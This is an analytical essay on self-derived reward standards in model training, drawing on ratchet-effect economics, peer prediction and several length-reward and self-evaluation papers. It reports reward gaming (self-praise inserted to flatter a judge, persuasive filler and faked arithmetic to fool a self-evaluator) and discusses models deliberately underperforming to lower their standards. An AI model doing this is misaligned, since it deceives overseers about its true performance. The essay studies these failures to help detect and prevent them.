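A frozen judge grades by the same standard throughout training, however much the model improves. Many designers want a standard that rises with the model, and the easiest way to get one is to reward the model for beating its own past score. Planned economies once set factory targets in much the same way, and economists have worked out how this affects effort.

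### The ratchet effect

In Soviet planning, a factory that met or exceeded its target got a higher target in later years. Bhaskar explains in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* that this reduced the manager's incentive to make an effort, and that capitalist firms have the same problem. Under this ratchet effect, performing well is worth less because it makes later standards stricter.

Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, models a factory whose output feeds back into its targets by an explicit rule. In a simple rule of this kind, the factory earns a bonus of $b$ for each unit of output $y$ above its target $q$. The planner then moves the target a share $\lambda$ of the way towards the latest output:

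$$q_{\text{next}} = (1-\lambda)\,q + \lambda y.$$

An extra unit today earns $b$. It also raises the next target by $\lambda$, the one after that by $\lambda(1-\lambda)$, and so on, and each increase takes something off a later bonus. For a factory that discounts the future at a rate $r$ per period, the extra unit is worth only

$$b\,\frac{r}{r+\lambda}.$$

If the discount rate is 10% and the target moves halfway to the latest output, the factory keeps a sixth of the bonus. If the target moves only a tenth of the way, it keeps half. The incentive stays positive in both cases, but the factory puts in less effort because the reward is smaller.

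*Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) drops the fixed rule. The planner revises the scheme after seeing how the firm performed and cannot commit in advance to how. Firms then produce less than they could, to avoid a more demanding scheme later. This is what happens when premise 4 of yardstick competition fails and the regulator does not keep to an announced rule.

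*Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found substantial ratchet effects in a laboratory experiment, but they nearly disappeared when workers and firms faced labour market competition. Workers who can leave presumably have less to fear from an employer that responds to good work by raising quotas, but a training run has no equivalent of another employer.

### What a comparison does to the ratchet

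A regulator could try to weaken the ratchet by also looking at a second firm. *Performance Comparisons and Dynamic Incentives* (Meyer and Vickers, 1997) shows that this can help or hurt, depending on what the two firms have in common.

In a simple version of their argument, each of two firms performs in two periods. Apart from effort, performance has two parts: a lasting trait, such as the quality of the firm's equipment, and a passing shock, such as the weather. Scale performance so that its variance is 1, and let $t$ be the share due to the lasting trait. Let $h$ be the correlation between the two firms' lasting traits and $s$ the correlation between their passing shocks. The correlation between their performances is then

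$$k = th + (1-t)s.$$

In each period, a firm earns its performance minus a standard. The second period's standard is the regulator's best prediction from what both firms did in the first. The prediction puts a weight $w$ on the firm's own performance and $v$ on the other firm's, and the usual equations for a linear prediction are

$$w + kv = t, \qquad kw + v = th.$$

Their solution is

$$w = \frac{t(1-hk)}{1-k^2}, \qquad v = \frac{t(h-k)}{1-k^2}.$$

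An extra unit of performance in the first period earns 1 immediately and raises the firm's later standard by $w$. Without discounting, the first-period incentive is therefore $1-w$. The table assumes $t = 0.5$. Its last column gives the incentive per firm, $1-w-v$, if one owner raises the performance of both firms together.

| | Weight on own performance | Weight on the other's | Incentive, separate choice | Incentive, joint choice |
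|---|---|---|---|---|
| No comparison | 0.50 | none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shared traits ($h=0.9$, $s=0.1$) | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Shared shocks ($h=0.1$, $s=0.9$) | 0.63 | −0.27 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

When the firms share lasting traits, such as similar equipment, the regulator learns about one firm from the other's results. It relies less on the firm's own results, so a good year raises that firm's standard less. When the firms share passing shocks, such as bad weather, comparing them filters out those shocks. A good year is then clearer evidence that the firm can do better, so its standard rises more sharply.

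Meyer and Vickers assume that each firm chooses its own effort, and the last column shows how much the results depend on that assumption. Under joint choice the standard rises by $w + v = t(1+h)/(1+k)$. When $k$ is positive, a comparison strengthens the incentive for separate firms and weakens it for a single owner exactly when $h$ exceeds $s$. With a comparison, a rise in the second firm's performance counts against the first, and the single owner bears the cost of both.

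Two modes of one model resemble the case of a single owner. Modes that share most of their abilities make a good comparison because $h$ is high, but spillover is then likely to improve both together.

### Strategic and mechanical ratchets

A training method can produce a strategic or a mechanical ratchet. In a strategic ratchet, the learner gives up reward now to face an easier standard later, as the factory manager does. In a mechanical ratchet, which requires no foresight, the standard tightens after each success until the reward runs out or the model sacrifices some unmeasured quality.

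Whether a model gains by holding back to keep its future standard low depends on the form of the reward. If the reward equals the gap between score and standard, a calculation like Weitzman's applies, and the later gains are always worth less than the initial loss. A factory still holds back because doing so saves effort, but a model has no such incentive unless the designer adds one, such as a length penalty.

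A model can gain from scoring low once if the reward is instead +1 for beating the standard and −1 for falling short. Suppose a model can score at most about 70, its standard is also 70, and the standard moves halfway towards each new score. With small random variation around its best, the model beats the standard about half the time and its reward averages zero. If it scores 50 once, it loses 1 and the standard drops to 60. It can then score 61, 62 and so on up to 70, earning +1 ten times in a row.

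Ordinary training would not teach a model this detour. An episode is one attempt, and the training step for attempt $n$ follows

$$r(y_n, q_n)\,\nabla \log \pi(y_n),$$

where $q_n$ was already fixed when the model produced $y_n$. After the attempt that scored 50, the step makes such attempts less probable. The ten wins come later, and training credits them to the ten attempts that earned them. Nothing carries the benefit of the lower standard back to the attempt that lowered it.

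Longer episodes could change this. An agent might work through a queue of similar jobs, with its speed on each job setting the target for the next and the total reward credited to the whole queue. Training would then reinforce a slow start if it led to a higher total. Tang and colleagues used a two-attempt version of this setup, with a bonus for improving on the first draft of a chart-drawing program, and the first drafts got worse. The same could happen if the designer trained a model to predict rewards across episodes, with the current standard as one of its inputs.

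Selection between runs can favour slow improvement without any change to the episodes. Under a win-or-lose reward, a run that reaches its best score immediately wins once and then about half the time, while a run that improves gradually wins almost every time. A developer who keeps the run with the highest total reward may therefore keep the slower one. A capable model that understood how its standard was set could also underperform deliberately, even if training had never rewarded it for doing so.

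### Beating one's own past score

An early large-scale use of a personal-best reward came from video compression. A video encoder decides how coarsely to store each frame, and finer frames take more data. In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) trained a system to make these decisions for the VP9 format. They started from MuZero, DeepMind's algorithm for planning in games such as chess and Go. The system had to maximize picture quality without exceeding a target data rate.

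Videos differ too much for one trade-off between quality and size to suit them all. With a fixed form of penalty, files averaged more than three times the size of the standard encoder's at the same picture quality. Mandhane and colleagues therefore kept a running average of the system's own past results for each combination of video and target rate. An encoding earned +1 if it beat this average and −1 otherwise. The comparison used the excess over the target rate if either the new encoding or the average exceeded it, and picture quality if neither did.

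A win-or-lose reward gives the most information when wins and losses are about equally common, and a standard that follows the system's own average keeps them that way. Mandhane and colleagues describe the result as a cycle in which better encodings raise the average, which the system must then beat with still better ones. But once improvement stops, the reward hovers around zero whether the system has become excellent or got stuck, and only an outside measurement can show which has happened.

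The system did well on outside measurements. On 3,062 clips, it needed 4.72% less data than the standard encoder for the same quality, and a variant that also rewarded smaller files needed 6.28% less. It exceeded the target rate on 20% of encodings, compared with 64% for the standard encoder.

The reward measured quality with PSNR, which is based on errors in individual pixels. It left out SSIM and VMAF, which are meant to reflect what viewers see. Most of the gain carried over to SSIM, where the saving was 3.68% (5.11% for the variant), but much less carried over to VMAF, where it was 0.53% (1.88% for the variant).

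These results do not test the strategic ratchet, because the system had little chance to learn one. Each episode was a single video, but the standard persisted between episodes, and the inputs Mandhane and colleagues list do not include the past averages.

### Matching one's own shortest correct answer

The same idea has spread to reasoning models, which often write thousands of tokens on problems that need a few hundred. A designer who wants shorter answers doesn't know how short they can be, but can estimate this from the length of the model's shortest correct sample.

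Yi, Wang and Li (2025), in *ShorterBetter*, take the standard from the current group. The model writes eight answers to a problem, and the shortest correct one sets a target length $L$. An answer of length $\ell$ earns

$$\alpha \cdot [\text{correct}] - 0.001\,|\ell - L|,$$

where the bracket is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ is 1 or 2. If none of the eight is correct, $L$ is their average length.

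Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2025), in *HAPO*, use a record instead. For each training problem, they store the length $h$ of the shortest correct answer the model has ever given. A correct answer earns 1 plus a length term,

$$\max\!\Big(\cos\!\big(\min(\tfrac{\pi}{2}\cdot\tfrac{\ell}{h},\ \pi)\big),\ -0.7\Big),$$

which is positive below the record, zero at the record and negative above it. A wrong answer earns nothing if it is shorter than the record and loses up to 1 if it is longer.

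Their own example shows the ratchet. The record is 500 tokens when the model finds a correct answer of 167 tokens, which earns 1.87. The record then drops to 167, so the same answer earns only 1 the next time. A correct answer of 334 tokens would have earned 1.50 before the discovery but earns 0.30 after it. The difference between the two answers' rewards has grown from 0.37 to 0.70, and this difference is what matters when the program compares them within a group.

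Huang and colleagues observed that the average answer length and the record "reinforce each other". Shorter answers make a new record more likely, and a lower record increases the pressure for shorter answers. On problems outside the training set, the average length levelled off after about four passes through the data.

Both methods made answers much shorter. Yi and colleagues' training shortened a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's answers to mathematics problems by 78 to 79%, while its accuracy rose by about three points. Huang and colleagues' record-based reward shortened the same model's answers by 49% on a different set of tests, while its accuracy fell from 64.1% to 62.2%.

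The true loss in accuracy is larger than that, because when Huang and colleagues trained the model for correctness alone, its accuracy rose to 66.0%. That training also produced more than half of the shortening. The length reward produced the rest, a further 31%, and lowered accuracy by almost four points.

The gains Yi and colleagues report also need careful interpretation. Their tests cut off answers at about 16,000 tokens, which hurts a model that writes long answers. Huang and colleagues allowed twice as many. Yi and colleagues' larger model improved by an average of seven points across four sets of mathematics problems, but more than half of that gain came from five extra correct answers on a set of 30.

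### How a record can mislead

The record for shortest correct answer can fall even if the model learns nothing, because more answers give more chances for a short one. If the lengths of its correct answers are spread evenly between 1,000 and 9,000 tokens, the shortest of eight will average about 1,900 tokens and the shortest of 80 about 1,100.

In *ExpThink*, Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that over the first 55 steps of a training run, average length fell from about 8,000 tokens to 6,300, while the average record fell from about 5,500 to 1,000. They conclude that the model could already solve problems far more briefly than it usually did. But part of the gap between average and record arises because the record keeps only the shortest solution.

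Lucky guesses make this worse. If one correct answer in a hundred is a 50-token guess, 80 correct answers have a 55% chance of including at least one. The record then stays at 50 tokens for the rest of training, and every solution that works through the problem looks wasteful. A standard taken from the current group would recover the next time the problem came up.

Bian and colleagues limit the damage by paying for correct answers even when they are long. An answer earns 1 if it is correct and at most 10% longer than the record, a smaller amount $c$ if it is correct but longer, and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose a long solution is right with probability $p$ and a short one with probability $q$. The short one earns more on average if

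$$q > c\,p.$$

The table shows this threshold for a problem that the model solves 90% of the time at full length, alongside the results Bian and colleagues got on 500 mathematics problems when they varied $c$. The small DeepSeek model started at 81.0% accuracy and 4,636 tokens.

| Pay for a correct but long answer | Short answers pay if right more than | Accuracy after training | Average tokens |
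|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% of the time | 43.6% | 314 |
| 0.3 | 27% | 70.4% | 651 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 82.2% | 1,417 |
| 0.7 | 63% | 84.8% | 2,343 |

When long correct answers received no reward, they scored the same as mistakes, and the model learned to guess. Bian and colleagues chose a reward of 0.5 for these answers, which kept accuracy slightly above the starting level. Even that setting can favor a large loss of accuracy, since a model that is right 90% of the time with long answers would score higher with short answers that are right half the time. Accuracy on the harder AIME problems was also seven points lower than with a reward of 0.7.

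A larger Qwen3 model did even better: its answers became 77% shorter on average across five sets of problems, and its mean accuracy rose from 66.7% to 70.1%. Stronger models may simply write more unnecessary text that can be cut. Not every reported gain reflects better reasoning, though. The small model's score on a set of graduate-level science questions rose from 16.0% to 25.4%, but each question had four options, so random guessing would score about 25%.

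### Where the shortening stops being free

Shortening answers can even help at first. Yi and colleagues found that wrong answers were on average over 5,000 tokens longer than correct answers to the same problem, so encouraging brevity also discouraged wrong answers. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) tracked this relationship during training under two length penalties. Shorter answers were more often correct at the start, but this advantage weakened as training went on. A stronger penalty also reduced accuracy more for the same amount of shortening.

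A length standard that only tightens keeps pressing a model to shorten its answers after the easy cuts have been made. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) describes models that improve at first and then collapse into answers too short to reason in, especially when the length penalty also applies to wrong answers. Restricting the length reward to correct answers did not reliably prevent this, and depending on how they started, some runs stayed stable while others suddenly lost accuracy and length midway through training.

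Yi and colleagues made training collapse within 100 steps with a very small change. They kept the reward for correctness, but when no answer in a group was correct, they set the target to the length of the shortest answer instead of the average length. A plausible reason for the collapse is that the model then learns to give short, wrong answers to hard problems, so it fails more problems and more groups have no correct answer. When they instead removed the reward for correctness and left the target unchanged, accuracy fluctuated wildly but training still ran. Much of the stability came from requiring that a correct answer set the standard.

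Reducing the weight of the length term may not protect accuracy. When Huang and colleagues halved it, accuracy fell further, from 62.2% to 59.6%. They suspected that the cause was the way GRPO rescales rewards, and the algebra partly supports this. If every answer in a group is correct, each reward is 1 plus the weight times the length term, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. The length term therefore exerts the same pressure on easy problems at any weight above zero. This explains why a smaller weight may not help, but it doesn't explain why accuracy fell further.

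It is harder to see what the shorter answers leave out than to see a fall in accuracy. Yi and colleagues had another model label each sentence of the reasoning on a set of mathematics problems. The share devoted to checking and correcting earlier steps fell by 14 percentage points, and because the answers were also much shorter, the total amount of checking fell by far more. Much of that checking was probably redundant, since the trained model also wrote less after first reaching the correct answer. But on HumanEval, a set of programming problems unlike the training data, the small model's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 62.8%. The reward covered correctness only on mathematics, so it did nothing to preserve habits that mattered on other tasks.

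### Frozen, lagged and live references

A designer who compares a model with itself must choose which version to use as the reference. A frozen reference is a checkpoint that never changes, a lagged reference follows the model slowly, and a live reference comes from the current weights, such as the other answers in a group. The designer can also use a record, which can tighten but never loosen. The table follows a model whose score rises from 50 to 70 and then falls to 60. The lagged reference moves halfway towards each score, far faster than a real one would.

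| Round | Score | Gap to frozen reference | Gap to lagged reference | Gap to best past score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 60 | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| 3 | 70 | +20 | +15 | +10 |
| 4 | 70 | +20 | +7.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 60 | +10 | −6.3 | −10 |
| 6 | 60 | +10 | −3.1 | −10 |

A lagged reference penalizes the decline at first, but if the score stays at 60, the reference falls to match it and the reward no longer reflects the lost ten points. With the record as the reference, the gap remains, but it would also remain if the 70 had been luck. There is no column for a live reference because the average gap between a group's answers and their own mean is always zero. A live reference ranks answers within a group well but doesn't measure whether the model is getting better. Huang and colleagues make the corresponding point about length, that if all the answers in a group are long, the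 shortest one still gets rewarded.

The frozen reference is the only one of the four that the model cannot move, which makes it an anchor. It also solves the commitment problem that troubled Freixas and colleagues, because a designer can bind a training program to a fixed standard simply by not updating it. Its weakness is that the model outgrows it. Suppose the reward is 1 for beating the frozen copy and 0 otherwise. Once the model wins 95% of the time, two thirds of all groups of eight contain only wins, and a group of identical rewards teaches nothing. (RLP's lagged copy offers no evidence on this choice, since it cancels out of the training steps.)

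Alibaba's Qwen Team tried a frozen reference in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), where it trained a model to predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent's action, such as what a terminal will display after a command. A judge compared the real response with two predictions, one from the current model and one from its initial checkpoint, and chose the closer prediction. The current model received a reward of 1 if the judge chose its prediction and 0 if not.

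Training converged slowly, which the Qwen Team attributes to the sparse reward and to the judge's unstable preferences when both predictions were plausible and differed only in surface form. A live reference scored in the same way would have had both problems, so the result is a reason to avoid win-or-lose verdicts from a noisy judge but only weak evidence against frozen checkpoints.

The version that converged stably had no self-derived reference. A judge rated each prediction from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including factual accuracy and consistency, and for part of the data a program also checked the prediction against fixed rules. Under this reward, the model learned to insert self-praise into the predicted responses, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised the judge's ratings without making the predictions more faithful.

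A frozen checkpoint would not necessarily have prevented this. It fixes what the model has to beat but leaves the judge just as open to flattery, and a model that flatters the judge can easily beat an initial checkpoint that has not learned to. The Qwen Team changed the scoring instead. The judge had to mark any predictable part of a response by exact match, so praise there did not raise the score, and the program's verdicts did not depend on the judge.

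## How much outside evidence a self-derived standard needs

Exact-match checks work only where someone already has the right answer, and right answers cost money, so a designer wants to know how few a training run needs. Researchers who study payments for human graders have a similar problem, which they call peer prediction. They need to work out how to pay people for reports that can be checked only against other people's reports.

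### Why agreement can be empty

When students in a large class mark one another's essays, an instructor who has no time to check the marks can reward each student for agreeing with another who marked the same essay. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser published a more refined scheme in 2005. It uses one student's mark to forecast another's, and rewards the first student according to the forecast's accuracy. If everyone else reads carefully and marks honestly, a student does best by doing the same.

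Honest reporting is never the only equilibrium. If all the other students mark essays by their length, a student who reads carefully will disagree with them more often. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that no general scheme based on reports alone can guarantee that honest work earns the highest reward. If judgments of length follow the same statistical pattern as judgments of quality, both earn the same reward, and judging length takes no effort. In some experiments, participants reported truthfully, but in one from 2014 they colluded on reports that contained no information.

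### What occasional checks change

Suppose half the essays are good, and two students mark each essay as good or bad. A student earns 1 point for matching the teaching assistant's mark if the assistant has checked the essay, and otherwise for matching the other student's mark. Students who mark by length always agree with each other but match the assistant only half the time. Students who read carefully are each right 95% of the time, so they agree with each other about 90% of the time. Reading an essay takes effort equivalent to losing 0.2 points.

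If the assistant checks a share $p$ of the essays, careful work pays both students better than empty agreement when

$$0.9(1-p) + 0.95p - 0.2 > (1-p) + 0.5p, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{0.3}{0.55} \approx 55\%.$$

If reading took no effort, the threshold would be 18%.

At these rates of checking, both students are better off if they change together. If one student changes alone while the other still marks by length, their marks match only half the time, so the student who changes needs a higher rate of checking to benefit. Gao and colleagues also consider a simpler scheme that pays a fixed amount for every unchecked essay, whatever mark the other student gives. The table shows how much checking each case needs.

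| | Reading costs 0.2 | Reading is free |
|---|---|---|
| Careful work pays better if both students change | 55% | 18% |
| Careful work pays better for a student who changes alone | 74% | 53% |
| Careful work pays better when unchecked essays earn a fixed amount | 44% | any checking at all |

Paying for agreement makes things worse here because it rewards the empty strategy on every unchecked essay. Gao and colleagues prove that the simpler scheme never needs more checks than a mixture of checks and peer prediction, provided that, without checks and ignoring effort, empty agreement would pay everyone more than honest work. The example meets this condition, since empty agreement pays 1 and honest work pays 0.9.

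In *Spot Check Equivalence*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object that this result holds the payments fixed. If a match with the assistant earned 10 instead of 1, the 55% threshold would fall to 6.5%, and larger payments could make it as small as the designer likes. In one of their simulations, two simple agreement schemes motivated effort better than a scheme that checked 60% of tasks. However, simulated workers who made no effort reported random noise, so they had no low-effort signal to agree on. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that such signals are common in practice. For example, people who rate chatbot answers can judge whether an answer sounds authoritative much more easily than whether it is true.

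### Peer prediction between language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply the idea to language models. Several models answer a question, and another model, the expert, estimates how probable each answer is. For every other answer $A_t$, an answer $A_s$ earns

$$\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t),$$

which is how much reading $A_s$ helps the expert predict $A_t$. Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models share the same beliefs about how answers are related, honest answers form an equilibrium and no other equilibrium pays more. This is compatible with the result about essay length, because each model in their theorem has only one piece of private information and therefore no cheap signal to agree on.

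One experiment tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to give deceptive answers. Four copies of Llama, one instructed to deceive, generated the training data, and an expert model with only 135 million parameters scored the answers. Training the deceptive model to prefer high-scoring answers recovered most of its lost accuracy and worked better than training it on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge model.

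But three of the four copies were honest. In a separate test with a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers outscored honest ones when two or three of the four copies were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still scored higher when two copies were deceptive, but results were mixed with three. A deceptive majority is the more relevant case for self-derived standards, because when one model writes all the answers, a fault in one is likely to appear in the others.

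The choice of expert also matters. Answers' scores correlated with their correctness at +0.19 when the expert had half a billion weights and at −0.16 when it had 7 billion. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on questions with known answers before choosing one, so even this method needs some outside evidence.

### From payments to gradient steps

The theory of checks assumes people who dislike effort and can foresee the reward from each strategy. Effort usually doesn't reduce a model's reward in training, so the thresholds for when reading takes no effort fit it better. But the 18% threshold compares two outcomes in which everyone has already changed. Gradient training can't jump from one outcome to the other. It makes whichever kind of answer currently gets more reward slightly more common.

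The effect of training therefore depends on how common careful answers are at the start. Suppose one model writes all the answers, some careful and some empty, and the payments are the same as for the students. Without checks, careful answers earn more only if they already make up more than 56% of the total. Training makes them more common above that threshold and eliminates them below it. Checking 10% of prompts lowers the threshold only to 50%, and checking 1% barely changes it. Training favours careful answers from any starting point only if more than 53% of prompts are checked.

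Other assumptions fit training better than they fit people. Gao and colleagues assume that everyone sees the same low-effort signal, which is extreme for students but plausible for copies of one model. The objection about payments is also stronger in training, because a designer can make a reward as large or as negative as needed without spending money.

### A few correct answers in the evaluator's prompt

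Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, found that very little checking was enough in one experiment. In their method, RLME, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solves a word problem from GSM8K. The same model then evaluates the solution by answering "Is the answer correct?" The reward is the logarithm of the probability it gives to "yes".

Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did with a reward based on the correct answers. When Rentschler and Roberts kept training far beyond that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward continued to rise. Solutions filled up with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". In one case, the model had to calculate how much more food a customer must order to reach an $18 minimum. The correct answer was 3, but the model gave 12 before doing any calculation,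 then wrote 18 − 18 + 12 = 12. Averaging the verdicts of four different evaluator models did not prevent the collapse.

They then put the correct answer into the evaluator's prompt for a fraction of the problems. With 10% of problems, accuracy remained stable throughout the long training run. With 1%, about one problem per training step, it declined only slightly.

Their explanation is that a few known answers anchor the evaluator's idea of correctness. But as in other self-judging loops, training changes the evaluator only as a side effect. The logarithm in the reward offers a more direct explanation, because it is nearly flat close to certainty but falls steeply towards zero. Persuading the evaluator to raise its "yes" from 90% to 99% adds only 0.1 to the reward. If an evaluator that has the correct answer gives a wrong solution a 0.1% chance of being right and a correct one 99%, the rewards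 differ by 6.9. With these invented figures, supplying the answers to 10% of problems would make the incentive to be correct about eight times as strong as the incentive to persuade on the other 90%. With answers to 1%, the two incentives would be similar.

This has the same effect as a large reward for matching the teaching assistant. It also depends on Rentschler and Roberts subtracting the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation. Dividing would put the checked and unchecked problems on the same scale, so 1% of the problems would have about 1% of the influence. Repeating the experiment with that division would test this explanation.

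It probably also helped that the model writing the solutions could not see which problems had checks and that its tricks were general habits of style, so a penalty on one problem discouraged them on all. The model's ability to solve most of the problems honestly probably helped too. If a model gets problems right only 10% of the time, 53% of groups of six solutions would contain no correct one. Checking those groups against the known answer would mark all six solutions wrong, leaving little basis for reinforcing one over another.

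### Whether a small share is enough elsewhere

The result comes from one small model and one easy set of problems, and experiments on harder mathematics are less encouraging. In *TraPO*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 problems with answers, and it averaged 39.4% on six tests. Adding 3,000 problems without answers, with rewards from majority votes or the model's own confidence, gave averages between 39.2% and 40.0%, so the self-derived rewards added almost nothing even when a quarter of the problems had answers.

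The answers also have to cover the right subjects. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues used problems that were half mathematics and half other subjects, and compared four self-derived rewards with and without correct answers for the mathematics half. Adding the answers improved mathematics results for three of the four rewards, but worsened results on other subjects for three of the four. The differences are small and come from single runs, but they don't suggest that checking answers in one subject protects results in another.

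Choosing which unlabelled problems to use worked better. For each one, Yang and colleagues tracked how the share of answers matching the majority changed during training. They kept those whose curve resembled the average success curve on labelled problems. With the same 1,000 labelled problems, the average rose to 42.6%. With 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled problems, it reached 45.6%, about the same as the 45.5% from training on 45,000 labelled problems. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoMin*, used labelled problems to learn how right and wrong solutions differ, and report beating fully supervised training with 10% of the labels. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) examines which problems are most worth labelling when the budget is limited.

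No single percentage can serve as a rule, because the amount of outside evidence needed depends on how strongly each check affects the weights, whether the checks cover the cases where the model goes wrong, and whether the model can already produce good answers in those cases.

### Whose answer to score

In *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (September 2026), Sun, Kao and colleagues hold the reward formula fixed and change only the answer it scores. Their model is given a photograph and a request, such as for something to hold soapy water. It reasons about the request, then draws a box around a suitable object and names it. The basic reward depends on how much this box overlaps with the correct one. They found that this reward permits "thinking drift", where the model draws the right box but its reasoning points to a different object.

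One method rewards good reasoning without examples of it by adding a term to the reward for the average probability that the model assigns to the words of an answer after its reasoning. One version uses the answer the model has just written, and the other uses the correct answer.

| Added reward | Names the right object after 500 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 83.7% |
| Probability of the model's own answer | 83.1% |
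| Probability of the correct answer | 85.1% |

Scoring the probability the model assigns to its own answer is another self-confidence reward, so it also rewards confident mistakes. If the reward uses the probability of the correct answer instead, the model still supplies the probability but can't choose the target, so it is rewarded only for reasoning that points to the correct answer.

The 0.6-point loss amounts to about 30 of 5,000 test examples and could be chance. The 2-point difference between the two versions is less likely to be chance, though repeated runs would make it more certain. After 100 steps the two versions were almost level, at 83.7% and 83.8%, and both were ahead of the basic method's 82.2%. If the experiment had ended there, the model's own answer would have looked as good a target as the correct one.

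### Testing a design

A developer can put any self-derived standard through four tests.

The developer sets aside questions with known answers and logs the accuracy of both modes on them throughout training, because the gap between the modes doesn't show which one has moved. For a judge, the log records how many wrong answers it accepts and how many right ones it rejects. The log would have revealed the collapse in RLME, but it can miss slow drift, because with 500 questions an accuracy near 50% is uncertain by about 4 points either way. It also doesn't cover subjects without known answers. A judge's log has to include newly written answers, or it will miss a writer that is learning to persuade the judge. If the developer uses the log to choose a checkpoint, the final measurement needs new questions.

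Comparing a model with a frozen checkpoint can show whether its reference standard has shifted. Suppose the performance mode goes from 60% to 62% while the reference mode falls from 50% to 42%. The gap has doubled from 10 points to 20, but measured against the original reference it has grown only to 12. For a judge, the developer can have the original and current versions grade the same answers. If the current judge accepts more of the old wrong answers than the original judge does, it has become more lenient. If the original judge accepts a larger share of the new wrong answers than of the old ones, the writer has become more persuasive. This comparison can miss faults the model had from the start, because the checkpoint has them too.

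Retraining with the reference frozen and everything else unchanged can help show whether the moving reference caused the drift. If the drift disappears, the moving reference was probably responsible. If it remains, the model may be exploiting a fixed weakness. Rentschler and Roberts saw little difference between using a frozen copy of the Qwen model as evaluator and using a live one, but accuracy eventually declined with two other frozen evaluators. Short runs can miss a late collapse, and a single run can miss a failure that depends on chance. Zhou's self-judging loop inflated its scores in three of five runs with Gemma. If the true failure rate is 60%, one run misses the failure 40% of the time and three runs all miss it about 6% of the time. A model can also outgrow a frozen reference, so a worse result with one doesn't prove that the moving reference was better.

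Even a reward based entirely on correct answers can damage something it doesn't measure, so it helps to check what the reward leaves out. When Sun and colleagues trained a model on box overlap, the share of correct boxes rose from 61.4% to 62.7%, but the share of examples with a correct box and the wrong object also rose, from 4.0% to 5.0%. Rentschler and Roberts tested for a similar problem by printing the correct answer in each question during training, then replacing it with a random one for the test. Models trained to be correct, whether by an answer key or by the evaluator, often produced reasoning to support the random answer. One correctly calculated a total of 366 downloads, then changed a monthly figure from 126 to 300 to reach the printed answer of 540. Models rewarded for solutions that lead logically to their answers stayed above 80% accuracy in this test.

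Such checks find only the faults that someone thought to look for, and they often rely on a substitute for what they are meant to measure. Sun and colleagues, for instance, inferred thinking drift from the object named in the final answer and did not assess the reasoning. A model that reasoned about the wrong object but named the right one would have passed.
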